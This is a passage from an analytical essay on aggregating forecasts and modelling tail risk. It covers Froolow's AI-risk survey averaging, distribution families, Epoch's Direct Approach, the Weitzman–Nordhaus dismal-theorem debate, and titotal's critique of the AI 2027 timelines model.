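The estimate therefore fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because the averaging rule changed twice, not because of uncertainty. Pooling the answers to each question by their odds and then multiplying gives 18.7%. Pooling them by the arithmetic mean instead gives 9.7%, and simulating leaves that unchanged. Pooling the simulated products by their odds then lowers the estimate to 1.6%. Pooling by odds raised the baseline because most of the confident answers to individual questions were high, but it lowered the final result because nearly all the extreme products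 were low.

### Keeping each person's answers together

Another reader proposed a test for the effect of mixing, and Froolow did the calculation. If people's answers to the six questions were unrelated, multiplying each person's own six answers would give the same distribution as multiplying answers from six different people.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
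| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Breaking the correlation (reading down a column) lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6%, a fall of 45%, and the geometric mean of odds from 2.3% to 1.6%, a fall of 30%. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds (reading across a row) divides the result by six or more. Together, the two changes lower the estimate from 17.3% to 1.6%, a factor of about eleven, and most of that comes from the switch in averaging rule. The comparison is slightly rough because some respondents skipped questions.

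Froolow took this to mean that ignoring correlation might roughly halve the result, and did not think this invalidated it when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for the 1.6% but harder to defend for the 9.6%, because an arithmetic mean of 17.3% is above the Future Fund's own 15%, and reporting it in the essay would have given the fund no reason to lower its estimate.

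The geometric mean of odds can also give a high figure. It puts the average of the respondents' direct answers at 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% it gives for the products of their six answers. Someone who answers 5% at three steps implies a total of at most about 0.01%, which few people would give if asked for the total. Respondents who gave such answers may not have thought through what they implied, or may have committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Either way, the 2.3% depends heavily on products that the respondents may never have looked at.

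### Aida and Bjorn

One commenter invented two forecasters to show the effect of mixing estimates. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step a 99% chance, so his overall probability is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally could combine their estimates in at least four ways.

| Procedure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
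| Average their totals | 47% | How likely is catastrophe if one of them is right about every step, and it is a toss-up which? |
| Mix their steps, then average the products | 2.6% | How likely is it if a separate coin toss settles who is right at each step? |
| Pool their odds at each step, then multiply | 20.6% | What total follows if they compromise on every step before anyone multiplies? |
| Pool the odds of their totals | 0.4% | Where do they end up if they compromise only on the total? |

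Froolow's headline procedure, which mixes the two forecasters' estimates across steps and then pools the odds of the products, would give 0.1%. That is the typical result, on a logarithmic scale, for a forecaster whose estimate for each step is drawn at random from one of the two.

The first two rows use the same averaging rule and differ only in dependence. Of the 64 ways to assign six steps to two people, only the one that uses Bjorn's estimates throughout gives a risk above 10%. Mixing therefore cuts the probability that Bjorn is right from substantial to very small, without any new evidence about him.

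The commenter argued that two people who disagree this much, in the same direction at every step, must have different pictures of how AI will go, rather than having made six separate misjudgements. If Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first step, a sensible person would also trust him less about the other five, but the mixing procedure still gives him the same weight. Assuming that one of them is right about everything is also too strong, because Bjorn could be right about the technology and wrong about how governments respond. Partial dependence would put the answer somewhere between 2.6% and 47%, and the commenter guessed that a suitable copula could express this dependence. The commenter later said that the example was a stronger argument against assuming independence than for using the arithmetic mean.

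### How correlated the answers were

Froolow had warned in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the essay's example, if copying human brains turned out to be the best route to advanced AI, that would affect both when AI arrives and how hard it is to align, so sampling the two independently would be a mistake.

When the commenter pressed the point, Froolow published the correlations between the survey's questions. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question about how hard alignment is. Froolow called this some evidence of a general factor of optimism, though too little to overturn the result. Another reader objected that correlations between the logarithms of the answers are what matter in a model that multiplies. An ordinary correlation hardly distinguishes 1% from 5%, even though switching from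 one to the other changes the product fivefold.

Froolow also counted the answers below 10%. Five respondents gave one, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, so ten people account for all 19. If 19 low answers were scattered at random over 42 people and six questions, about three people would have two or more, and probably nobody would have three. In the survey, five people had two or more, and three of those had at least three. These numbers are small, but the respondents with several low answers are the ones whose six answers multiply to nearly zero. Mixing spreads the low answers across more chains. Only 24% of respondents gave any answer below 10%, but about 38% of randomly mixed chains would contain one.

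The essay's second defence is a shortened model. Froolow merged some steps that might be the same step, leaving four, and sampled from those. The share of very low-risk chains fell somewhat, and the geometric mean of odds hardly moved. This is decent evidence that the low figure doesn't depend on having exactly six steps, but it is weak evidence about correlation, because the four remaining answers still come from different people. Merging all six steps would be the same as keeping each person's answers together, and in that calculation the arithmetic mean nearly doubles.

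Froolow also checked the spreadsheet by varying Carlsmith's six numbers by no more than 1% and sampling from the results. This gave almost exactly Carlsmith's point estimate, as expected, because different kinds of average nearly agree when the values being averaged are close together. The spreadsheet's arithmetic is therefore probably correct, but the check doesn't test whether six answers from six people belong in the same chain.

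The survey result was also sensitive to extreme answers. When a reader asked what would happen without them, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, about four people at either end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Only the fifth step, whether humanity can contain a misbehaving AI, still had answers that differed by a factor of ten. Froolow acknowledged this as an important limitation that the essay had missed.

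### Which average to bet on

With the answers kept together, the two averages are still 17.3% and 2.3%, so anyone who wants to act on the survey has to choose between them. The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as odds at which it would be about equally happy to take either side of a bet, and one commenter used that definition to argue against the headline figure.

Suppose a gambler wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with even chances, and nobody can tell which. The probability of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these is 25%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 9%. Now offer the gambler $80 for a win against $20 for a loss. At 25% the bet is worth $5 on average, and at 9% it seems to lose $11. A gambler who played many rounds, with a new second coin each time, would in fact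 make about $5 a round. (The commenter's first example used chances of 1% and 99%, for which both averages give 50%. The difference appears only when the possibilities are lopsided.)

Froolow replied that both averages had a plausible defence and that he weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds. Which rule suits a group of experts forecasting the same event is debated. But the essay presents its 5,000 chains as possible worlds, one of which is ours, and the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean for possible worlds with known probabilities. Another reader showed this from the essay's own output. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the chains. Those chains alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total probability, so the total can't be 1.6%.

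For someone who trusts all 42 respondents equally and takes each one's six answers at face value, the probability to use is therefore 17.3%. This figure is only as reliable as the answers, which came from volunteers in communities that already worried about AI. But it does not depend on assuming that a person's view of alignment is unrelated to their view of containment.

### Opinions and possible worlds

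Froolow's main answer to the critics was that no single average is enough, because what to do depends on the whole distribution. In one example from the discussion, a buyer thinks a house has roughly a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The buyer then learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those have a 50% chance of fire each year while the others have about 1%, so no house has a 10% risk. The buyer should first find out who wired the house, then rewire or sell it if the bad electrician did, but can skip the expensive insurance if someone else did. Froolow argued that a funder should likewise prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world, and should spend much more on finding out which one we live in.

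The argument is sound for houses, where Smith either did the wiring or didn't, but it is harder to apply to the survey. Imagine one respondent who is sure that a literal coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another thinks that alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Both would answer 50%, but only the second believes in high-risk and low-risk worlds and would value finding out which is ours. Froolow deliberately asked for single numbers, planning to get the distributions from the sampling, and some respondents complained that one number couldn't express a view with two peaks.

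So the spread of the 5,000 chains measures how much people disagree, after mixing has rearranged their disagreement. Froolow's claim that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3% depends instead on how much the risk varies between the worlds that any one person considers possible, and the survey didn't collect that information. Mixing also distorts the disagreement itself. Half of the evidence from Aida and Bjorn points to a risk of 94%, but 57 of their 64 mixed chains have a risk below 1%.

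The skew is real, because when several uncertain probabilities are multiplied, most of the possible products are usually below the mean, which a few high ones raise. A funder who hears "17%" shouldn't assume that all 42 people think the risk is about 17%. Froolow's most practical recommendation also doesn't depend on the 1.6% estimate. Of the steps that concern loss of control, the one that best separated dangerous chains from safe ones in the simulation was whether humanity could contain an AI that was trying to take power. That step also accounts for most of the gap between the experts and everyone else, and that comparison uses no mixed chains.

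## What lognormal, log-uniform, bounded and power-law distributions say about extremes

Froolow's respondents gave one number for each step. A modeller who wants a distribution instead usually collects two or three percentiles and picks a shape that passes through them. The percentiles determine most of the middle of the distribution, but the shape alone determines the probabilities beyond the outermost ones.

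### Why modellers choose each family

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. When that curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{median}=e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2},\qquad p\text{th percentile}=e^{\mu+\sigma z_p},$$

where $z_p$ is the same percentile of the standard bell curve (1.28 for the 90th, 2.33 for the 99th, 3.09 for the 99.9th). The usual reason for choosing this family is that the quantity is a product of many factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve as long as no single term dominates. The approximation is worst in the tails, and it can fail altogether if the factors share a cause.

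The log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios between two ends, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(X\le x)=\frac{\ln(x/a)}{\ln(b/a)},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

Modellers use a log-uniform distribution when they can set a minimum and maximum but have no idea where the value lies between them, as Forethought does for several inputs to its takeoff model. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out an argument from E. T. Jaynes that supports this choice. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should hold the same beliefs whether the units are dollars or cents, and only a density proportional to $1/x$ has that property. But the total probability under such a density is infinite unless the modeller cuts it off at both ends. Jaynes's argument doesn't determine where those limits should be, and the worst case depends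 on the upper one.

Some inputs have hard limits, such as a success rate, which lies between 0 and 100%. The triangular distribution takes a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and its density connects them with straight lines. The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 with a density proportional to $x^{p-1}(1-x)^{q-1}$, and the two exponents can make it flat, humped or concentrated at one end. PERT, which SaferAI uses in its cyber models, is a beta distribution rescaled to fit the same three numbers as the triangular, with a mean that gives the most likely value four times the weight of either end. With a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, the triangular has a mean of 37 and a 4.4% chance of exceeding 80, while the PERT has a mean of 23 and about a 0.1% chance of exceeding 80. So even when an expert has set the maximum, the choice of distribution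 can change the probability of a value near it by a factor of more than thirty.

A power law describes a tail in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Above some starting point $x_0$,

$$P(X>x)=P(X>x_0)\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Under a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ of 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, and with an exponent of 2 it is a hundred times as rare. The mean is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Modellers choose a power law when records of past events fit this pattern, or when they fear that the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible.

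### The same two percentiles with different tails

Suppose an expert gives $1 million and $100 million as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the damage from a type of attack. These numbers are invented, and the amounts below are in millions of dollars.

A lognormal with a 10th percentile of 1 and a 90th percentile of 100 has a median of 10, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The 90th percentile is ten times the median, so $\sigma=\ln 10/1.28=1.80$. The mean is $10\,e^{1.61}$, or about 50. The 99th percentile is $10\,e^{4.18}$, or about 650, and the 99.9th is $10\,e^{5.55}$, or about 2,600.

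If a log-uniform distribution has its 10th percentile at 1 and its 90th at 100, the middle 80% of its probability covers two factors of ten. The full range therefore covers 2.5 factors of ten, from $10^{-0.25}=0.56$ to $10^{2.25}=178$. The mean is $(178-0.56)/\ln(10^{2.5})$, about 31.

The power-law version is the same as the lognormal up to the 90th percentile, which is 100, and has a tail with exponent 1 above it. In that tail, the chance of exceeding $x$ is $0.1\times100/x$, or $10/x$, which is 1% at 1,000 and 0.1% at 10,000.

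A triangular distribution confined to positive values cannot fit these percentiles, because its 90th percentile is at most about 13 times its 10th. A PERT distribution cannot fit them either, since its limit is about 18 times. A beta distribution can fit if it concentrates probability near zero. The simplest beta distribution that fits has $P(X\le x)=(x/125)^{0.48}$ and a maximum of 125.

| Distribution | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
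|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, from 0 to 125 | 29 | 40 | 122 | 124 |
| Log-uniform, from 0.56 to 178 | 10 | 31 | 168 | 177 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 50 | 650 | 2,600 |
| Lognormal with a power-law tail, exponent 1 | 10 | infinite | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The medians of the four distributions differ by at most a factor of three, but their 99.9th percentiles differ by a factor of 80. The probability of a loss above $10 billion is zero under the beta and the log-uniform, about 1 in 16,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 1,000 under the power law.

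The choice of tail therefore greatly affects expected harm and the probability of crossing rarely reached thresholds, but it affects medians much less. Changing one input's distribution only above its 90th percentile affects at most 10% of the runs in a simulation, so the new median of the output must lie between the old 40th and 60th percentiles. The mean has no such limit, and under the lognormal the worst 1% of cases already account for 30% of it.

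Data near the 90th percentile can hardly show which tail is right, because the lognormal falls almost exactly as fast there as the power law, with a local exponent of 0.98. The lognormal's exponent then rises to 1.5 at the 99th percentile and 1.9 at the 99.9th. A power law doesn't always predict larger extreme losses than a lognormal. With an exponent of 2, the same attached tail gives a 99th percentile of $316 million and a 99.9th of $1 billion, both below the lognormal's. It overtakes the lognormal only at losses of about $150 billion, to which both assign a chance of roughly one in 20 million.

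An infinite mean loss seems unrealistic because nobody can lose more than the world contains. Capping losses makes the mean finite, but how much the choice of cap matters depends on the power law's exponent. With an exponent of 1, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion raises the mean by about 40%, from about $117 million to $163 million. With an exponent of ½, the same change raises the mean about tenfold, from about $2 billion to $20 billion, so the choice of cap largely determines the result.

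### Intervals that are too narrow

These calculations assume that the expert's percentiles are accurate. If the expert's 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, the figures of 1 and 100 are really the 20th and 80th percentiles. Refitting the lognormal to them raises its mean from 50 to about 420, its 99th percentile from 650 to 5,800 and its 99.9th from 2,600 to 47,000. Switching from the original lognormal to the power-law tail raised the 99th percentile only to 1,000 and the 99.9th to 10,000. The power-law tail gives a higher probability than the refitted lognormal only for losses above about $1.5 trillion, which both put at roughly 1 in 150,000. Except for the mean and for events rarer than that, a fairly ordinary amount of overconfidence therefore distorts the estimates more than the choice between a lognormal and a power law does. A modeller can check for overconfidence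 by asking the expert questions with known answers and counting how often the intervals contain them.

### The Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, a 2023 forecast by the research institute Epoch AI, shows how a poll can shape the tail of a distribution. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It assumes that a model can do science if experts can't distinguish its scientific writing from a scientist's. Epoch used scaling laws, which relate a language model's errors to its size and training data, to calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the two apart. Human judges need more text, so Epoch multiplied this amount by a "slowdown factor". The more easily people are fooled, the less computation the model needs and the earlier it is forecast to arrive.

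Nobody had measured the slowdown factor. Epoch polled its own staff and fitted a lognormal with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290. These figures imply a $\sigma$ of about 1.63, a mean of about 200 and a 99th percentile of about 2,400. The factor cannot be below 1 by definition, because human judges would then be better than an ideal one, but the fitted lognormal puts just under 1% of its probability there.

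The lognormal is convenient because products of independent lognormals are also lognormal. Epoch also estimated, with 80% confidence, that a model must produce between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (fragments of words) before human judges catch it. Dividing this threshold by the slowdown factor gives the threshold for an ideal judge. The threshold's interval spans a factor of 111, and the slowdown factor's interval spans a factor of 66. If the two are independent, the interval for the result spans a factor of about 540. Multiplying the widths would give 7,300, which is too wide because two extreme values seldom occur together.

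Epoch compared the resulting requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. The median arrival date was 2029, the 10th percentile was 2025 and the 90th was 2084. Epoch presented these dates as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view. No change on the scale of the industrial revolution had occurred by the end of 2025, an outcome that was about 90% likely under the model.

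Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested how the date depends on the poll, using an interactive version with a median of 2033. Changing the slowdown factor's 80% interval from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039. An interval of 2–5, for people who judge almost as well as an ideal judge, moved it to 2076. All three intervals describe lognormals, but they differ in centre as well as width, and those differences affect a median far more than the shape of the tail does.

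Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. Very high slowdown factors imply that models already trained should have been transformative. They were not, so the program gives those values less weight. Such evidence can make one tail of an input nearly irrelevant without reducing the influence of the other.

The scaling law itself had error margins that were far too small. Epoch took it from a DeepMind study of a language model called Chinchilla, and in 2024 tried to reproduce the fit. As Convergence Analysis recounts, Epoch concluded that margins as narrow as DeepMind's would need about 600,000 data points, when the study probably had about 400. Error margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so these were nearly forty times too narrow. In the Direct Approach, one coefficient had a value of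 411 with a standard deviation of 25. The new fit put it at 2,085, which is 67 of those standard deviations away, too far for any choice of tail on a bell curve of that width to have made it plausible. A change in another coefficient partly offset this, but in a separate version of the model with later dates, the new fit still brought the median forward from 2054 to 2044 and raised the chance of arrival by 2030 from 10% to 19%.

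### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A modeller who fits a $\sigma$ and then treats it as known is overconfident in the same way. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman shows that admitting $\sigma$ is uncertain can overturn a cost-benefit analysis. He asks how much consumption people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in about two centuries, when climate change may have made everyone poorer.

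Set today's consumption at 1, call future consumption $C$, and let $Y=\ln C$. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to someone who consumes $C$. If $\eta$, which measures aversion to risk, is 2, then halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. The answer to Weitzman's question is then

$$\beta\,E[C^{-\eta}]=\beta\,E[e^{-\eta Y}],$$

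where $\beta$ discounts the future. If $Y$ follows a bell curve with a known mean $\mu$ and a known spread $s$, this equals $\beta\,e^{-\eta\mu+\eta^2s^2/2}$, an ordinary finite number.

Suppose instead that $s$ is unknown and people must estimate it from a finite number of observations, having started without a view about its scale. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ replaces the bell curve with Student's $t$-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has power-law tails. As $Y$ falls, its probability now shrinks only like a power of $|Y|$, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. That growth outpaces the fall in probability, so the average is infinite however many observations there are. The lognormal mean of 50 above would also be infinite if the modeller had estimated $\sigma$ from data in this way.

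Weitzman did not believe that people should pay an infinite amount, so he set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tied it to a parameter $\lambda$, the value of avoiding death as a multiple of annual consumption. Under the dismal theorem, the amount people should pay grows without limit as $\lambda$ does. For an individual life $\lambda$ is about 100, and for civilisation it is presumably much more. Weitzman calculates that with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and $\eta=2$, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With $\lambda=100$ the same formula gives 33%, and with $\lambda=10{,}000$ it gives 98%. The amount is now finite, but it depends on $\lambda$, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten.

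In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a power law and a bell curve to the upper half of the distribution of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. They are still fairly close at 6°C, where the chance of at least that much warming is 6% under the power law and 2% under the bell curve. At 10°C, the chance is 1.4% under the power law and 7 in 10 million under the bell curve.

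### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the kind of climate economics Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the issue with a rule on how far from a fault people may build. Suppose the rule requires 100 metres to protect against earthquakes expected once a century. If planning for much rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the tail doesn't matter much. If the distance changes a lot but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and beyond, there is no best policy, and he calls this strong tail dominance. The dismal theorem concerns strong tail dominance, and Nordhaus argues that Weitzman has not shown that climate change is a case of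 it.

Nordhaus objects to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, it means that people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. Nordhaus also thinks ice-core records let scientists rule out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C, and a hard limit like that removes the infinity.

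Nordhaus also points out that a heavy tail alone is not enough for the theorem to hold. If the chance that consumption falls below $c$ shrinks in proportion to $c^{a}$, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite whenever $a$ is greater than $\eta$. To estimate $a$, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, but those for the most extreme collapses were about 2.3. He concluded that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if $\eta$ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold seems to be one too high, because his exponents describe the cumulative distribution, for which the condition is $\eta\ge a$. The data still support Nordhaus, but less strongly than he says, because with the estimates for the worst collapses $\eta$ would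 only have to be about 2.3, not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered the first version of these arguments by pointing out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same family of utility functions that Nordhaus was calling unrealistic. If these functions' behaviour near zero is untrustworthy, Nordhaus's results also depend on an arbitrary choice, as Weitzman had been arguing. In 2011 Weitzman called infinity "a side show". Critics can remove it with a cap, a floor or a thinner tail, but the large finite number that remains depends on details of the chosen fix that nobody can check.

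Millner reviewed the dispute and agreed partly with each side. Some critics had noted that even if the first unit of wealth saved for the future has infinite value, it doesn't follow that people should give up everything, because once they have saved a finite amount, the next unit has finite value. Millner replied that this holds only if people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty, which no climate policy guarantees. But he accepted the objections to the utility function. A modified function gives finite answers that depend little on the tail. The dispute is then about how bad a catastrophe would be for society, which work on probability distributions can't settle.

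*Testing the dismal theorem* estimated how heavy the tails are in the output of three widely used climate-economy models. The results from two of the models did not support the theorem. The results from the third supported it at low discount rates, with most of the estimation methods.

Weitzman argues that a decisionmaker who gives even odds to a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis should lean towards the heavy-tailed one when setting policy, because underestimating the risk of a catastrophe would do much more harm than overestimating it. Averaging the probabilities in his climate example also favours the heavy tail. At 10°C, the power law gives a probability of 1.4% and the bell curve gives 7 in 10 million. Their arithmetic mean is 0.7%, which is half the power law's figure and 10,000 times the bell curve's. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds instead gives 0.01%. A panel that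 uses this second method can therefore lose most of the tail probability even when half its members believe the tail is heavy.

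## Timelines models and the shape of the growth curve

Epoch's Direct Approach extrapolated computing power. The best-known timelines models since then instead extrapolate a measure of AI ability called METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. An 80% horizon of one hour means the AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. To turn the horizon into a date, a modeller has to choose a formula for how it grows, and formulas that fit past data equally well can give dates decades apart.

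### How the AI 2027 model produced a date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and they published a timelines model to support it. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because a distribution with a long late tail has its peak before its median.

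The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineers and does it much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version takes these steps:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would have. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, chose 1.5 months of work, and Eli Lifland chose 10 years.
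3. Work out how long the horizon takes to grow that much.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the total, because better AI speeds up AI research.

The forecasters drew most of the inputs from lognormal distributions and repeated the calculation many times. For step 3, they gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a faster, "superexponential" curve.

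Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time $T_0$, so a horizon that starts at $H_0$ reaches

$$H(t)=H_0\,2^{t/T_0}$$

after time $t$. Under the superexponential curve each doubling takes a fraction $\alpha$ less time than the one before. The forecasters set $\alpha$ at 10% and the first doubling at 4.5 months, so the second takes 4.05 months, the third 3.6, and so on. The time needed for $n$ doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

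$$t=T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

However large $n$ becomes, this sum never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. Solving for $n$ and putting it into $H=H_0\,2^n$ gives the horizon at any time:

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative (−6.6 when $\alpha$ is 10%), so the horizon grows to infinity as the bracket shrinks to zero. That happens at $t=T_0/\alpha$, which is 45 months here and doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target.

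The table shows the months that steps 1 to 3 produce with these inputs, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. The last two rows use a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds for the AI, which a Reddit user tried in the published code.

| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
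| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve and eight months on the superexponential one. Assuming the AI starts 60 billion times worse adds more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but at most 16 months on the superexponential one.

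The formula therefore concentrates probability in the early years. The forecasters' 80% interval for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so the 80% interval for the time until the curve reached infinity was 25 to 90 months, regardless of beliefs about current AI or how good a coder it takes to replace a person. In the Reddit user's nanosecond test, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs had to complete the 36 extra doublings.

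### titotal's critique

The forecasters' write-up did not include the formula for $H(t)$. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal derived it from their description and code. titotal accepts that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wants strong evidence for this particular curve and found little.

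The original model included no uncertainty in $\alpha$ or the starting horizon. The time the curve takes to reach infinity is inversely proportional to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 15%, as in the caption of a graph that accompanied the scenario, the curve reaches infinity after 30 months instead of 45.

The forecasters' main argument for shrinking doublings was that going from week-long to year-long tasks may take fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long tasks. titotal doubts this, especially for language models, because short tasks have far more tutorials and worked examples to train on. A more general argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must reach infinity at some date. The forecasters did not rely on this argument in the AI 2027 model, but they did in their next one. If this argument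 is sound, growth must eventually outpace any exponential, but the speedup may not have begun yet, and each doubling need not take 10% less time than the last.

titotal also ran step 5 backwards. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up algorithmic research by about 10%, and that this boost grows by a constant factor with each unit of progress. Extended back to 2022, the same equation makes progress in 2025 about 66% faster than it was then. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help over that period was 3% to 30%. Because step 5 applied to every run, even the runs labelled exponential were superexponential by the end.

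A second version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, began with the date at which AI would max out RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with a ceiling that the forecasters had assumed. But instead of this fit, the simulation code used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland told titotal that the fit had only "informed" those dates. The model then used another time-horizon extrapolation and a series of estimated delays, so most of the objections to the simpler version still applied.

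The underlying problem is a shortage of data, as METR had measured only 11 models. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to those data. The fits were nearly indistinguishable, but one curve reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any of them.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
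|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, in line with all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

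In August 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters still thought full coding automation was in the future, so the first two curves were too fast, at least for someone who shares Jurkovic's view of what a superhuman coder needs. METR's long-run exponential now looks too slow, because METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months but now estimates about 3.5 months for recent models, which *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes as tenfold growth a year.

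Growth can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed an acceleration, and a pair of straight lines predicted those three best. On a logarithmic scale, this means exponential growth followed by faster exponential growth, apparently because of reasoning models. A hyperbolic curve, which keeps accelerating and reaches infinity at a finite date, did less well.

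Newer measurements may not settle the question, because the longest tasks are few and the best models solve most of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. AI 2027's model took the horizon as an input with no uncertainty.

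### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and made several corrections. Lifland agreed to drop the forecasters' argument that shrinking release delays supported superexponential growth. Companies used to hold models back for longer before release, so a trend based on release dates makes recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland also agreed that the graph the team had circulated to show its prediction didn't represent the model's output. A revised version published in June 2025 treated $\alpha$ as uncertain.

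AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, admits "important limitations and a few outright errors" but rejects most of the criticisms. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The reply defends the exercise by comparing it to wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody can predict the war, and argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

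That seems right as far as it goes, and titotal objected less to building toy models than to people basing life decisions on them. The corrections are more telling evidence, because they moved the median by 27 months without any new data about AI. Readers could not have anticipated that shift from any distribution over the model's inputs, since the errors were in its structure.

### The AI Futures Model

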